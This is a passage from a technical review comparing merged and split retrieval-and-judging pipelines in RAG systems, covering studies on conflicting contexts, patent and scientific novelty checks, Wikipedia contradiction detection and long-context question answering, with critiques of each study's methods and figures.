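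CDD was also less accurate than standard RAG with the original contexts, at 67.2% compared with 84.9%. Based on both sets of results, CDD would be more accurate overall only if more than about 54% of questions came with altered contexts. Chen and colleagues tried using CDD only where a quick check suggested a contradiction. This version applied CDD to 30% of the altered cases and got 68.5% right, only about one point more than expected from choosing 30% at random.

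Chen and colleagues also ran a deliberately extreme test on 500 questions about popular misconceptions, with the misconception as the only retrieved passage. Standard RAG got 15.0% right and CDD got 62.0%. Real searches rarely return only a falsehood. The same questions weren't tested without the passage, so it's unclear how many of standard RAG's wrong answers the passage caused. The scores also don't distinguish a model that repeated the misconception from one that hedged or refused.

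CDD raised accuracy with altered contexts much less for the Claude models than for Gemini. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 81.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 76.0% to 80.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 79.4% to 82.0% for Opus 4.6, but Chen and colleagues didn't run paired significance tests on these gains. The Claude models also scored higher than Gemini without CDD, perhaps because the alterations, which Gemini wrote, were better at misleading Gemini.

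The written steps also seem to play a different role in Gemini than in the Claude models. Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the reasoning and had the model finish its answer. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, but the Claude models' accuracy barely changed. The inserted sentence is partly an instruction, so Gemini may have been following it as well as building on its earlier reasoning. For the Claude models, there is little sign that the written resolution of the conflict determined the answer. If a compliance officer reads such a resolution, it may have had little influence on the verdict.

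### A study in which only the search changed

A search can also mislead by returning a true document that a later one has overridden. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) studies this with software vulnerabilities, where a disclosure announces a security flaw and a later release note announces the fix. An engineer asking whether the flaw is still unpatched uses much the same words as the disclosure, so a search by similarity of meaning tends to return the disclosure and miss the release note. In one example, the release note ranked 420th among 2,300 documents.

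Bacellar collected 159 real pairs of disclosures and release notes and compared two ways of searching. One returned the five documents closest in meaning to the question. The other used a keyword search to find the disclosure and then looked up the release note linked to the same vulnerability. In both cases, GPT-4o-mini used the results to answer the same questions about whether the flaw had been patched.

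| | Search by meaning | Keyword search and lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Release note among the results | 28.3% | 97.5% |
| Model correctly says "patched" | 61.0% | 82.4% |
| Model wrongly says "not patched" | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| Model gives no clear verdict | 0% | 1% |

Bacellar calls the better method "two-stage", but both stages are part of the search. In both conditions, the model received all the results and produced its verdict in a single call. The study is therefore evidence that better search helps, not that separating search from judgement does. A separate judge would have had the same trouble with the results of the first search.

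With the first search, GPT-4o-mini never gave an uncertain answer, even though the release note was missing in 114 of the 159 cases. It correctly answered "patched" in at least 52 of those 114 cases. Other documents may have mentioned the fix, but some of these answers may have been lucky guesses.

With the better search, the model gave 26 wrong verdicts, although the release note was missing in only four cases. So in at least 22 cases, the model called a flaw unpatched even though the note announcing the fix was in its context. A judge that received only the note might have got some of these right, but Bacellar didn't test that. Every flaw in the study had been patched, so a program that always answered "patched" would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show whether the better search also leads the model to call unpatched flaws patched.

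### Asking the same step on its own

If a crowded context causes errors, some of them should disappear when the model is asked the same question without that context. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using 2,500 examples from a mathematics dataset. When a model's final answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step in the reasoning and classified the error. If the step contained a false fact, the larger model rewrote that fact as a standalone question, and the researchers asked the original model that question without the earlier reasoning.

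For nearly 70% of the hallucinations, the model answered correctly when asked the question on its own. Hu, Hu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the fact but that its earlier reasoning caused the error. In the stronger Thinking model, errors from missing knowledge were rare, but many of these context-related errors remained.

This is the most direct support in these experiments for the idea behind using a fresh context, but it has two weaknesses. A rewritten question may be clearer than the original step and so easier to answer. More importantly, a second attempt can succeed by chance. Suppose a model gets some fact right 70% of the time, whatever its context. If the researchers take only the cases it got wrong and ask again in a fresh context, it will get about 70% of them right. Regenerating the faulty step within the original reasoning would show how many errors disappear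 without a fresh context, but the procedure doesn't include this control.

The experiment also didn't involve retrieval. The misleading context was the model's own reasoning. The 70% figure is a share of hallucinations, so it doesn't mean that a fresh context would correct 70% of all wrong answers.

### What happens inside the model

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to the one it is producing. In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) worked with a group called retrieval heads, which Wu and colleagues had found by hiding a fact in a long text and measuring how often each head helped copy it.

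Gema and colleagues switched these heads off, or "masked" them, by multiplying their output by zero. They expected the masked model to be worse at using its context and so to hallucinate more. They then ran the normal and masked models side by side and favoured the tokens that the normal model preferred more strongly:

p(token) ∝ p_normal(token)^(1+α) / p_masked(token)^α

The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and in the main version it grows as the normal model becomes less certain.

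Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is about to state how many years a firm must keep its records. The normal model gives "five" a probability of 0.6 and "two" a probability of 0.4, while the masked model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With α = 1, "five" scores 0.6² / 0.3 = 1.2 and "two" scores 0.4² / 0.7 ≈ 0.23. After the scores are scaled to sum to 1, the probability of "five" is 84%. If masking the heads had changed nothing, it would have stayed at 60%.

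One test, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in a passage with a different name, so the passage may contradict what the model learned in training. The model should follow the passage. The correction raised the score of Llama-3-8B from 60.6% to 66.1% and that of Llama-3-70B from 76.1% to 79.8%. It made little difference on questions that the 8B model had to answer from memory (56.6% before and 56.4% after on one set). This suggests that retrieval heads matter more for using context than for recalling facts.

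An older method did better on NQ-Swap, raising the two scores to 74.2% and 84.7%. It compares the model's predictions with and without the passage and favours whatever the passage made more likely, which directly reduces the influence of trained knowledge. But both methods make a model rely more on its context, which helps when the passage is right but could make answers worse when someone has planted a false value in it.

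Masking gives causal evidence, because Gema and colleagues changed the heads and observed the effect on the output. Yang and colleagues provide both causal and correlational evidence. For the correlational evidence, they trained simple classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activity, whether it had just received a correct or a corrupted result from a calculation tool. The classifiers scored at least 0.993 for all three models they examined, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result is only correlational because it shows that the difference is detectable inside the model, but doesn't show that the model uses it when it answers.

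The researchers then took the average difference in a model's activity between corrupted and correct results and added it to the model's activity as it wrote. This generally made the models repeat fewer corrupted values. At one setting, it also made Qwen3-30B more accurate with corrupted results without harming its accuracy with correct ones. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B didn't show a similar gain, and the strongest setting lowered all three models' accuracy even when the tool was right. The internal signal therefore has some causal influence on whether a model repeats a bad result, but strengthening it doesn't reliably produce the right answer. These tests involved arithmetic, so the result may not carry over to retrieved text.

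### Correct passages that the model ignores

Models can also stick to what they learned in training when the passage is right. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the most common failure in RAG. They broke questions into smaller ones and had three older models answer each from the passages alone, from the passages and their own knowledge, and without passages. They call the evidence "overridden" when a model fails with the passages alone but succeeds in either of the other two conditions. This happened with 28.4% of the medical sub-questions and 42.3% of those from HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The medical figure was 38.2% for Llama-3-8B and 12.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

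These rates probably overstate the problem, because a model can also fail with the passages alone when they don't contain the answer, and then succeed from memory. In one of Elchafei and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o mini was asked about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier. It gave no answer from the passages alone, wrongly answered "Bosnian" when it could also use its own knowledge, and correctly answered "Serb" with no passages. This fits the rule for overridden evidence, but the passages seem to have led the model away from the right answer.

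Zhang, Peng and colleagues' paired contexts give cleaner evidence. One part of their benchmark uses original passages, and a matching part uses passages that contradict real-world facts. A model passes a pair if it gives the passage's answer when the key information is present and abstains when it is missing. Gemma-4-31B passed 70.7% of the pairs with original passages but only 34.8% of those with contradictory ones. It still chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 69.7% of the contradictory pairs, so in most of the failures it gave an answer other than the one in the passage, probably the fact it had learned in training.

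When a company checks its policies, a prompt that tells the model to override the context if it conflicts with established facts could make the model reject a new rule. If the law changed from a two-year to a five-year retention period after the model's training, the current regulation contradicts what the model learned, just as a planted falsehood would. The search can supply evidence that the training data can't, such as the date the new rule took effect or a later document that repeals the old rule, but only if it retrieves that evidence and passes it to the judge.

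## Merged and split pipelines in novelty checks and contradiction searches

In novelty checks and contradiction searches, the answer is a comparison between texts, as it is when a company checks its policy against regulations. The most direct test of splitting such a task used patents. In *Is It Novel and Why?*, Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026) had language models judge novelty either in one call or in a series of calls. Splitting made the models better at identifying which parts of an invention were new, but worse at judging whether the invention as a whole was new.

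### One call or one call per feature

A patent claim is a sentence that defines what an applicant wants to protect as a combination of features. For example, a claim might describe classifying text by converting it into tokens, feeding the tokens to a neural network, and mapping the output to labels. The claim is novel over an earlier document if that document fails to disclose at least one of the features.

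Knappich and colleagues' dataset, FiNE-Patents, has 3,658 claims from the European Patent Office, half of them novel, and they tested the models on 1,844. The claims that aren't novel come from original applications. An examiner rejected each one in a written opinion that lists which passages of an earlier patent disclose which features. The novel claims come from granted patents, after the applicant reworded them to overcome such an objection. The models always received the earlier patent the examiner had cited, so they had to find the right passages in a document of roughly 11,700 words but never had to find the document itself.

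In the one-call workflow, the model received the claim and the whole earlier patent, about 17,000 tokens on average. In one response, it returned the features, the relevant passages for each, a label for each feature (fully, partially or not disclosed) and a verdict on the claim.

The split workflow had three stages:

1. A simple rule cut the claim into features at semicolons and line breaks. In one variant, a model did the cutting.
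2. For each feature, a new call received the feature, the full claim and the whole earlier patent. It returned the relevant passages, a label and a short summary.
3. A final call received the claim, the passages from stage 2 and the summaries, and gave the verdict.

This used 129,000 tokens per claim, more than seven times as many, and stage 2 accounted for 95% of them. It took only 2.5 times as long, because the calls for a claim all begin with the same patent and the server could reuse its processing of that text.

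This workflow splits the comparison by feature but doesn't fully separate searching from judging. Each call in stage 2 does both in one step, with the whole patent in its context. Only the final call works from evidence notes in a fresh context.

### Better on features, worse on claims

The table shows the results for two models. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy, the share of claims each system labeled novel, and the number of novel (912) and other (932) claims in the test set.

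| Model and workflow | F1 for novel features | Accuracy on claims | Novel claims called novel | Other claims called novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, one call | 38.6 | 61.4% | 81% | 58% |
| Qwen3-30B, split | 53.7 | 57.9% | 97% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, one call | 44.7 | 69.1% | 70% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, split | 59.7 | 63.3% | 43% | 17% |

Knappich and colleagues treated the text that the applicant had added as the novel part of the claim, and scored each model by how well the features it called novel overlapped with that text. The smaller model with the split workflow scored higher than the much larger model with one call. Most of the gain from splitting came from catching more of the added text. The share caught rose from 44.9% to 73.8% for the smaller model and from 52.7% to 81.8% for the larger one.

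The gain is probably smaller than it looks. The feature score covers only the novel claims, so wrongly finding novel features in the other claims doesn't lower it. With the split workflow, the smaller model called 80% of those other claims novel, so it probably made this error often. The gain also depends on how the claim is divided into features. In the one-call workflow, the model chose the features itself. When a model also chose them in the split workflow, the smaller model's F1 was 48.2 instead of 53.7, which removes more than a third of the improvement.

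Splitting hardly changed how well the models found passages. The F1 for matching passages to features rose from 14.7 to 14.9 for the smaller model and from 19.2 to 20.9 for the larger one. The improvement on features therefore seems to come mostly from judging each feature more carefully. The F1 scores are low partly because examiners don't cite every relevant passage.

The split workflow used far more computation, so a lack of computation doesn't explain the drop in accuracy on whole claims. When Knappich and colleagues instead averaged several one-call answers from the larger model, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 70.7%. They didn't match the amount of computation between the two methods, but the result suggests that the extra tokens could have been used better.

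Accuracy on whole claims is also an imperfect measure. A small classifier that saw the claims but not the earlier patents got 75.2% right, more than any of the language models. It had learned from training examples that amended claims tend to contain certain phrases, such as "characterized" or "in that the". The language models don't seem to have relied on these clues, because they did about as well on 278 claims that the classifier got wrong as they did overall. On those claims, the split workflow no longer put the larger model at a disadvantage (65.5%, against 65.1% with one call), but the smaller model still did worse with it (57.2% against 62.2%).

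Knappich and colleagues didn't measure hallucination directly. For example, they didn't check whether the summaries matched the patent. The closest figure is the last column of the table, because calling a claim novel contradicts the evidence when the earlier patent discloses every feature. By that measure, splitting made the smaller model hallucinate more and the larger model less. But splitting also raised the share of novel claims that the larger model rejected from 30% to 57%. Those rejections contradict the evidence too, because the earlier patent doesn't disclose every feature of a novel claim.

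### What went wrong in the final verdict

In one of two further runs with the smaller model, the final call received the selected passages without the summaries. Accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, about the same as with one call, and the share of all claims that the model called novel fell from 88.5% to 75.3%. The summaries had carried the earlier calls' conclusions into the final call's fresh context. A split can therefore fail because the evidence note contains too much, as well as because it leaves something out.

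In the other run, the final call used the examiner's passages, and accuracy was 61.6%. So even with better passages, the final verdict was no more accurate than with one call. This differs from Bacellar's study of software vulnerabilities, where better search led to more correct verdicts. However, the examiners had chosen their passages for the original claims, so they may not have covered the wording that applicants added later.

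Another possible explanation is that errors compound. A claim lacks novelty only if the earlier patent discloses every feature, so one false "not disclosed" is enough to make it look novel. If each of n features has an independent chance e of receiving that false label, then:

P(the claim wrongly looks novel) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

A system can judge individual features well and still judge claims poorly. Claims in the dataset have about six features on average, so with a 10% error rate per feature, 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47% of the non-novel claims would look novel. With twelve features, this would rise to 72%. Keeping the figure to 10% with six features would require an error rate per feature below 1.8%.

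The smaller model fits this pattern. It called 80% of the non-novel claims novel, which is what the formula gives for six features with an error rate of about 24% per feature. But the formula applies only if a strict rule combines the labels, and in this study a model gave the final verdict and could have ignored a doubtful label. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that misunderstands the earlier patent's terminology may get several features wrong at once. If all the errors fell on the same claims, a 10% error rate per feature would make only 10% of the non-novel claims look novel.

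The larger model is harder to explain this way, because it erred in the opposite direction. Its feature calls marked 81.8% of the added text as novel, so a strict rule would probably have approved most of the novel claims. The final call approved only 43% of them. It may have overruled the feature calls or treated "partially disclosed" as disclosed. Knappich and colleagues don't report what a strict rule would have produced from the same labels. Calculating this would need no new model calls and would show how much of the loss came from the final call.

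### Scientific novelty checkers

The patent models started with the right document. A researcher checking whether an idea is new has to find the relevant papers first, and the quality of that search seems to matter a great deal.

*Scideator* (Radensky, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that suggests research ideas and checks their novelty. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier account of the checker, with largely the same tests. The checker is a split pipeline. It collects papers through keyword and passage searches, then keeps the 100 most similar to the idea. A model ranks these by how closely they match the idea's application, purpose, mechanism and method of evaluation. A separate model call receives the top ten and labels the idea "novel" or "not novel".

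One test kept the judging prompt and model fixed and changed the search. It used 58 ideas that overlap with known work, so the right answer was always "not novel".

| Search method | Ideas correctly called "not novel" |
|---|---|
| Full search, ranked by matching aspects of the idea | 89.7% |
| Full search, ranked by general relevance | 13.8% |
| Similarity ranking only | 10.3% |
| Passage search only | 8.6% |
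| Keyword search only | 5.2% |

The gap between the first two rows is surprisingly large. Shahid and colleagues report that the two methods shared about eight of their ten papers on average, so most verdicts must have depended on just one or two papers each. That is plausible because a single earlier paper can show that an idea isn't new. Of the 58 ideas, 45 came from published papers, and the decisive paper may often have been the idea's source.

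A checker that always answered "not novel" would have scored 100% on this test, so the test can't show whether papers that look closer to the idea push the judge towards "not novel" even when the idea is new. The judge also had no way to answer "cannot tell". When the search missed the important paper, "novel" could be faithful to the ten papers in the context but false about the literature. Most of these failures are probably search errors rather than hallucinations by the judge.

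The other test kept the ten papers fixed and changed the judging prompt. GPT-4o agreed with expert labels on 68% of the ideas with a plain prompt and 81% with a prompt that included examples labelled and explained by experts. With the novelty prompt from AI Scientist, an automated research system, it agreed on 47%. Shahid and colleagues also tried the prompt from another system, AI Researcher. With that prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 78% of the ideas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 56%.

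These differences are based on few test ideas. Shahid and colleagues report 32, while Radensky and colleagues report 43 with the same scores. Some of the scores, such as 78% and 59%, are possible with 32 ideas but not with 43. With 32 ideas, the gap in score between the best prompt and AI Researcher's is one idea. The two experts who labelled the test ideas also supplied the examples for the best prompt, which gave that prompt an advantage.

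AI Scientist's low accuracy score is a poor measure of how often it hallucinates, because in 18 of the 32 cases it reached no conclusion and received a default verdict. Shahid and colleagues describe that default as "novel" in one place and "not novel" in another.

Together, the tests show that both the search and the judging prompt affect the verdict. The checker ran the two stages in separate contexts throughout, so the tests don't show whether that separation is needed.

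Radensky and colleagues also watched 17 computer science researchers use Scideator's novelty checker. The researchers changed their assessments most when the checker called an idea "not novel". They could check that verdict by reading the papers it cited, but a "novel" verdict is much harder to check because it is correct only if no existing paper contains the idea.

### An ablation that scored faithfulness

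*MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026) presents a system that writes novelty reports on research papers. The system breaks a paper into separate contributions, then searches for and analyses related work on each. It also draws on a "memory" of how research fields developed. Finally, one agent checks the report's statements against the papers they cite, and another corrects errors.

The ablation used 50 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and scored faithfulness out of 10. A version that generated the report directly scored 7.78. Adding the separate analyses and the final check raised this to 8.43, and adding the memory raised it to 8.76. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the scores by answering yes-or-no questions about each report, with access to the related papers.

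This is closer to a measurement of hallucination than the accuracy scores above. But the first increase combines two changes. *MemoNoveltyAgent* credits it to the final check, but no version of the system had the check without the separate analyses. A good check might raise the faithfulness of a report from a merged step just as much. Human graders ranked the full system above two competing systems on faithfulness, which supports the automatic scores, but they didn't grade the ablated versions.

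### Searching Wikipedia for contradictions

A contradiction search is asymmetric in the same way as a patent check. One genuine conflict shows that a statement is inconsistent with a collection, but a "consistent" verdict requires every comparison to find no conflict. The number of comparisons can also be far larger. Sami and colleagues' collection has 1.5 million pairs of clauses, so a model that wrongly flagged one pair in every thousand would report about 1,500 false conflicts.

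Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system called CLAIRE to find contradictions within Wikipedia. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but Costa's article gave a birth date in 1902, which would have made him 34.

CLAIRE is an agent that alternates between searching and reasoning, so its findings can guide the next search. It also has a "clarify" tool, which looks up people or things with similar names and explains the differences, and an "explain" tool, which has a model describe an unfamiliar term. CLAIRE outputs a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the fact is to be inconsistent.

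Semnani and colleagues compared it with two split pipelines. Both retrieve 20 passages with a fixed search. One gives all 20 to a single judging call. The other judges each passage in its own call and flags the fact if enough passages contradict it. On the test set, one contradicting passage was enough. The table shows each system's AUROC, the chance (in per cent) that it scores a randomly chosen inconsistent fact higher than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing would score 50.

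| System | GPT-4o, test set | GPT-4o, validation set | o3-mini, validation set | Llama-3.1-70B, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 75.1 | 80.9 | 68.1 | 69.5 |
| One call for all passages | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 70.9 |
| One call per passage | 72.2 | 78.4 | 77.0 | 65.6 |

With GPT-4o, the interleaved agent, CLAIRE, has a small lead, which is weak evidence against splitting. But with o3-mini it does much worse than either pipeline. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since o3-mini rarely gave a score between 0.1 and 0.9, and AUROC depends on how well the scores rank cases. CLAIRE's accuracy with o3-mini was 76.3%, slightly above the 75.7% for one call over all the passages.

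Even the lead with GPT-4o is hard to attribute to interleaving. CLAIRE can take up to ten steps and gets 15 passages per search, so it may see more evidence than the pipelines, although Semnani and colleagues describe the totals as comparable. The test facts may also favour CLAIRE, because annotators labelled them using evidence it had gathered, and a contradiction it missed could be labelled "consistent". The lead is also no larger than the effect of an ordinary search improvement. Reranking the passages raised CLAIRE's AUROC by 2.8 points and the single-call pipeline's by 2.0.

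CLAIRE is also only partly merged. Its published prompts include one for a separate verifier, which receives the fact, the passages and the clarifications and returns the score. The comparison is therefore better evidence about whether interim findings should guide the search than about whether the searcher should also be the judge.

In the tool ablation, CLAIRE had the highest F1 on the validation set when it could use both "clarify" and "explain". The ablation only removed tools from the agent, so it doesn't test splitting, but it does suggest that a judge needs background information as well as the passages that seem to conflict. All the systems often confused people or things that share a name. In one example, an article gave 1859 as the birth year of a Jonathan Browning, while another gave 1805 because it was about his father. A judge with a fresh context would need a note saying that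 these were two different people.

Judging each passage alone also has a more basic limit, which is that some contradictions appear only when passages are combined. One Wikipedia article dated the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second article said that the sentence was on a seal from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dated the sentence on that seal to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. Neither the second nor the third article contradicts the first on its own, so a system that judges them in separate calls cannot detect the contradiction, however accurate each call is.

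The test results also show signs of compounding errors. The published accuracy and F1 imply that the pipeline with one call per passage caught about 95% of the inconsistent facts but also flagged about 52% of the consistent ones, compared with about 44% for the single-call pipeline and about 42% for CLAIRE. If the 20 passages were independent, a false-alarm rate of only 3.6% per passage would produce the 52%. These facts were unusually difficult because Semnani and colleagues had used a simple filter to select ones that already looked suspicious.

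False alarms are much rarer on ordinary facts, but so are real contradictions. Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts chosen at random from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them. The 21 false alarms were about 3% of the facts without a confirmed contradiction, but nearly half of the flags. A company searching a mostly consistent library for contradictions should expect a similar share of false alarms among its flags, even from a fairly accurate system.

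CLAIRE can still be useful when a person checks its output. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with other tools of their choice. One editor complained about how often CLAIRE was wrong.

### Contradictions within one document

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, separated finding suspicious sentences from checking them. Their documents were short, averaging about 38 sentences, and roughly half contained a planted inconsistency. They first asked a model whether a document contradicted itself and which sentences were responsible. They then deleted those sentences and asked again until the model found nothing more. In a final call, they had a model re-examine all the collected sentences and drop the ones that didn't seem inconsistent.

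With both GPT-4o and Llama 3.2-90B, this method was arguably the best of four at picking out the inconsistent sentences, but no method was clearly best at judging whether the document contained any inconsistency. Splitting also helped more with the parts than with the overall verdict in the patent result, but here the design guarantees part of that pattern. The method keeps the yes-or-no answer from its first call, and its final call must return at least one sentence, so no later step can correct a false alarm.

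Tan and colleagues also tried a version in which the final call could return no sentences, which would change a "yes" to a "no". They preferred the restricted version because it gave the best balance between finding the right sentences and returning few sentences overall. A company that wants to avoid false accusations of non-compliance might be better off with the version that can return none.

### How few direct tests there are

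None of the eight studies in this section merges searching with comparing while keeping everything else the same. Knappich and colleagues come closest, but their split workflow still searches and judges each feature in one call. None of the studies covers duplicate detection or compliance checks. The closest ablation for compliance is still the one by Guo and colleagues, who removed a filter for unsupported justifications but didn't merge any stages.

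Some studies of split systems don't test the comparison step in their ablations. *Novelty-Aware Agentic Retrieval* (Han, 2026) describes a prototype that turns each retrieved paper into a short structured record and compares the records instead of the original text. This is close to a judge that works only from evidence notes. The ablation lists only which of five kinds of output each version produces, such as records, overlaps between papers and a table of research gaps. The full system produces all five and plain RAG produces none, but this doesn't show whether the overlaps are real. One outside rater gave the overlaps 4 out of 5 for correctness, but was rating an earlier version of the system.

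At the other extreme, *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that do the whole patent examination in one run. The agents search more than a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers, open the documents that look relevant, and write a decision. On 1,000 US applications, Qwen3.6-27B matched the examiner's decision 87.6% of the time, the best result of any model tested, but it cited only 19.5% of the documents that the examiner had cited. First decisions on US applications are usually rejections, so a model could often be right without finding the evidence. Qwen3.6-27B could also have found other documents that justify a rejection, so the missing citations don't prove that it hallucinated.

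Wang and colleagues also recorded the stage at which the agents missed the examiner's documents. Claude Opus 5, which found the most, had 48.7% of them in its search results, opened 35.6%, and cited 32.4% in its decision. It missed most of the documents in the search itself. Most of the other misses happened when it chose which results to open, based on little more than titles and abstracts. Wang and colleagues didn't test a split version, so it's unclear whether a separate model with a fresh context would have opened more of the right documents from the same search results.

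## Merged and split steps in question answering and fact-checking

Researchers have run more ablations on question answering and fact-checking than on novelty checks or contradiction searches, although most of these ablations used small or old models. In the question-answering experiments, a model writes down the relevant facts before it answers. In the fact-checking experiments, it drafts a text and then checks its own claims, with or without the draft in its context. Both tasks differ somewhat from comparing two documents. A question usually has one short answer, which may be in a single passage, but concluding that a policy complies requires checking every rule that might apply to it.

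### Finding facts before answering

Li, Verga and colleagues, who developed the retrieve-then-reason method ALR² in 2024, began by testing whether models struggle to retrieve and reason in one step. They hid two short codes in up to 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. Most models could find either code on request. But when Command R+ had to find both and join them in the right order, it succeeded 70% of the time with 16,000 tokens of text, 16% with 32,000 and never with 64,000. Asking it to write out the relevant sentences first raised these figures to 84%, 86% and 56%, though it still always failed at 128,000.

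They then tried four prompts on real questions, using the smaller model Command R and texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. HotpotQA questions need several linked facts, and SQuAD questions need only one. The table shows how often the model's answers exactly matched the reference answers.

| Prompt | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Retrieve sentences, then answer | 53.3% | 53.1% |
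| Quote and answer in one response | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Condense the text, then answer from the condensed version alone | 39.2% | 43.3% |

Retrieving first improved results on HotpotQA but worsened them on SQuAD. Li, Verga and colleagues suggest that the model retrieved too much for questions that need one fact, since it returned 7.5 sentences on average. With the quoting prompt, it returned only 2.2 sentences, which may be too few for HotpotQA. The better prompt therefore depends on how many facts the question needs, and a company checking a policy doesn't know in advance how many rules apply.

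The last row is the only one in which the answering stage had a fresh context, and it had the lowest scores. But this is weak evidence against fresh contexts, because the prompt was a poor fit for the task. It was designed to remove a user's opinions from a question, and it required the model to extract the "unbiased" part of the input as a single paragraph, even when the input was as long as a book. The length of the text can't be the only reason for the low scores, though, because the prompt also did worse than answering directly at 4,000 tokens (43.0% against 51.6% on HotpotQA).

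### Retrieved facts that aren't in the text

About 61% of the supporting sentences Command R listed were absent from the text. In one example, the question was what else, besides the Apple Remote, could control the program the remote was designed for. The right answer was the keyboard's function keys. Command R listed as a supporting fact that the Siri Remote, a later device, was also compatible with the program, and then answered "Siri Remote". The answer followed from the listed facts, so a checker that compared it only with those facts would have approved it.

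The 61% figure probably overstates how often the model invented facts, because the test counts a sentence with one changed word as absent from the text. But the model also found only 34% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. It still did better on HotpotQA than when it answered directly, perhaps because the full text stayed in its context and it could recover what its list had missed, which a judge with a fresh context couldn't have done.

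Li, Verga and colleagues fine-tuned Command R (trained it further on examples) to copy out the supporting sentences and then answer. The share of listed sentences that were not in the text fell to 0.29%. The share of necessary sentences it found rose to 69%, so it still missed almost a third of the evidence. A retrieval stage can therefore hallucinate badly when a model is only prompted, but hardly at all after training.

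As a control, Li, Verga and colleagues trained another copy of Command R on the same questions to answer directly. It scored 68.3% on HotpotQA, and the two-stage version scored 76.7%. Most of the improvement over the original 45.9% therefore came from training, and the retrieval step added 8.4 points. The retrieval step helped much more with long texts, adding 4.4 points at 4,000 tokens and 17.8 at 128,000. The trained retrieval step also helped on SQuAD overall (72.1% against 64.2%), although it lowered the score at one of the six lengths. These scores measure accuracy, and the researchers measured hallucination only in the retrieved sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether the final answers became better supported.

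### Searches that need a judgement

Splitting finding from judging works only if the model can find the evidence without making the comparison. It can do this when searching for "rules about transaction records", but not for "rules that require more than two years", because then it has to compare each rule with a number as it searches.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, tested retrieval from lists of made-up entries. Given 100 entries, GPT-4o always found the one with an exact value, but it found the one whose value fell within a range only 38% of the time. With four entries, it found the one within the range 97% of the time, so it could make the comparison, but not reliably for 100 entries at once.

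Telling the model to think step by step raised accuracy from 38% to only 47%. Telling it to examine every entry in turn and write "yes" or "no" raised accuracy to 100%, but took about 1,500 tokens of output instead of 12. Finding several matching entries was harder. When GPT-4o had to list the ten students out of 100 who had attended a given university, it never got the whole list right with the ordinary prompt. It got the whole list right 20% of the time when it checked every student in turn, and 90% of the time when it also rewrote a running list of matches each time it found one.

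Yu and colleagues estimate the number of steps this takes as:

N + (n² + n) / 2

N is the number of entries to check and n is the number of matches. The second term is the number of steps needed to rewrite a list as it grows from one item to n. For ten students among 100, this gives 100 + 55 = 155 steps.

GPT-4o did all of this in one context, with every distractor present. On this simple task, it needed more steps rather than a separate judge. That supports including a merged arm with an equal budget in any test of splitting, since a split pipeline that checks clauses one at a time might succeed because of the one-by-one checking rather than the split. The entries were artificial, though, and a line of code could have found the right ones. Deciding whether a clause applies to a bank's customers is much harder than checking whether a number is within a range.

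### Reading the results in batches

*Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025) split the search results instead of the task. A keyword search ranked Wikipedia pages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro received them in batches, starting with the highest-ranked. For each batch, it either answered the question or reported that the answer wasn't there, in which case it got the next batch. Each call still found and judged the evidence in one step, but with less irrelevant text to search through.

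The batch method was about as accurate as a single call with the top 100 pages. It scored 57.8% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, compared with 57.2% for the single call. On two other question sets, the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other. The main benefit of the batch method was that the model read fewer pages, 65 to 77 on average instead of 100.

The method was weak on batches with no relevant page, which Gemini should have rejected but answered 54.3% of the time. Some of those answers may have been right, because annotators may not have marked every page that contained the answer. Adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt, half of them showing correct rejections, made no significant difference. Accuracy dropped considerably when Wang, Ma and Kumar reversed the order, so that the model had to reject an average of 3.8 irrelevant batches before it reached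 a relevant page.

This problem would be worse in a contradiction search. In question answering, a good search puts the relevant page near the top, so the model seldom has to reject many batches. In a library of mostly consistent rules, nearly every batch contains no contradiction, so false alarms would build up, as they seem to have done in the Wikipedia pipeline that judged each passage in its own call. Newer models may reject such batches more reliably than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the false-alarm rate would have to be very low for the method to work in a large library.

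### Copying after reasoning

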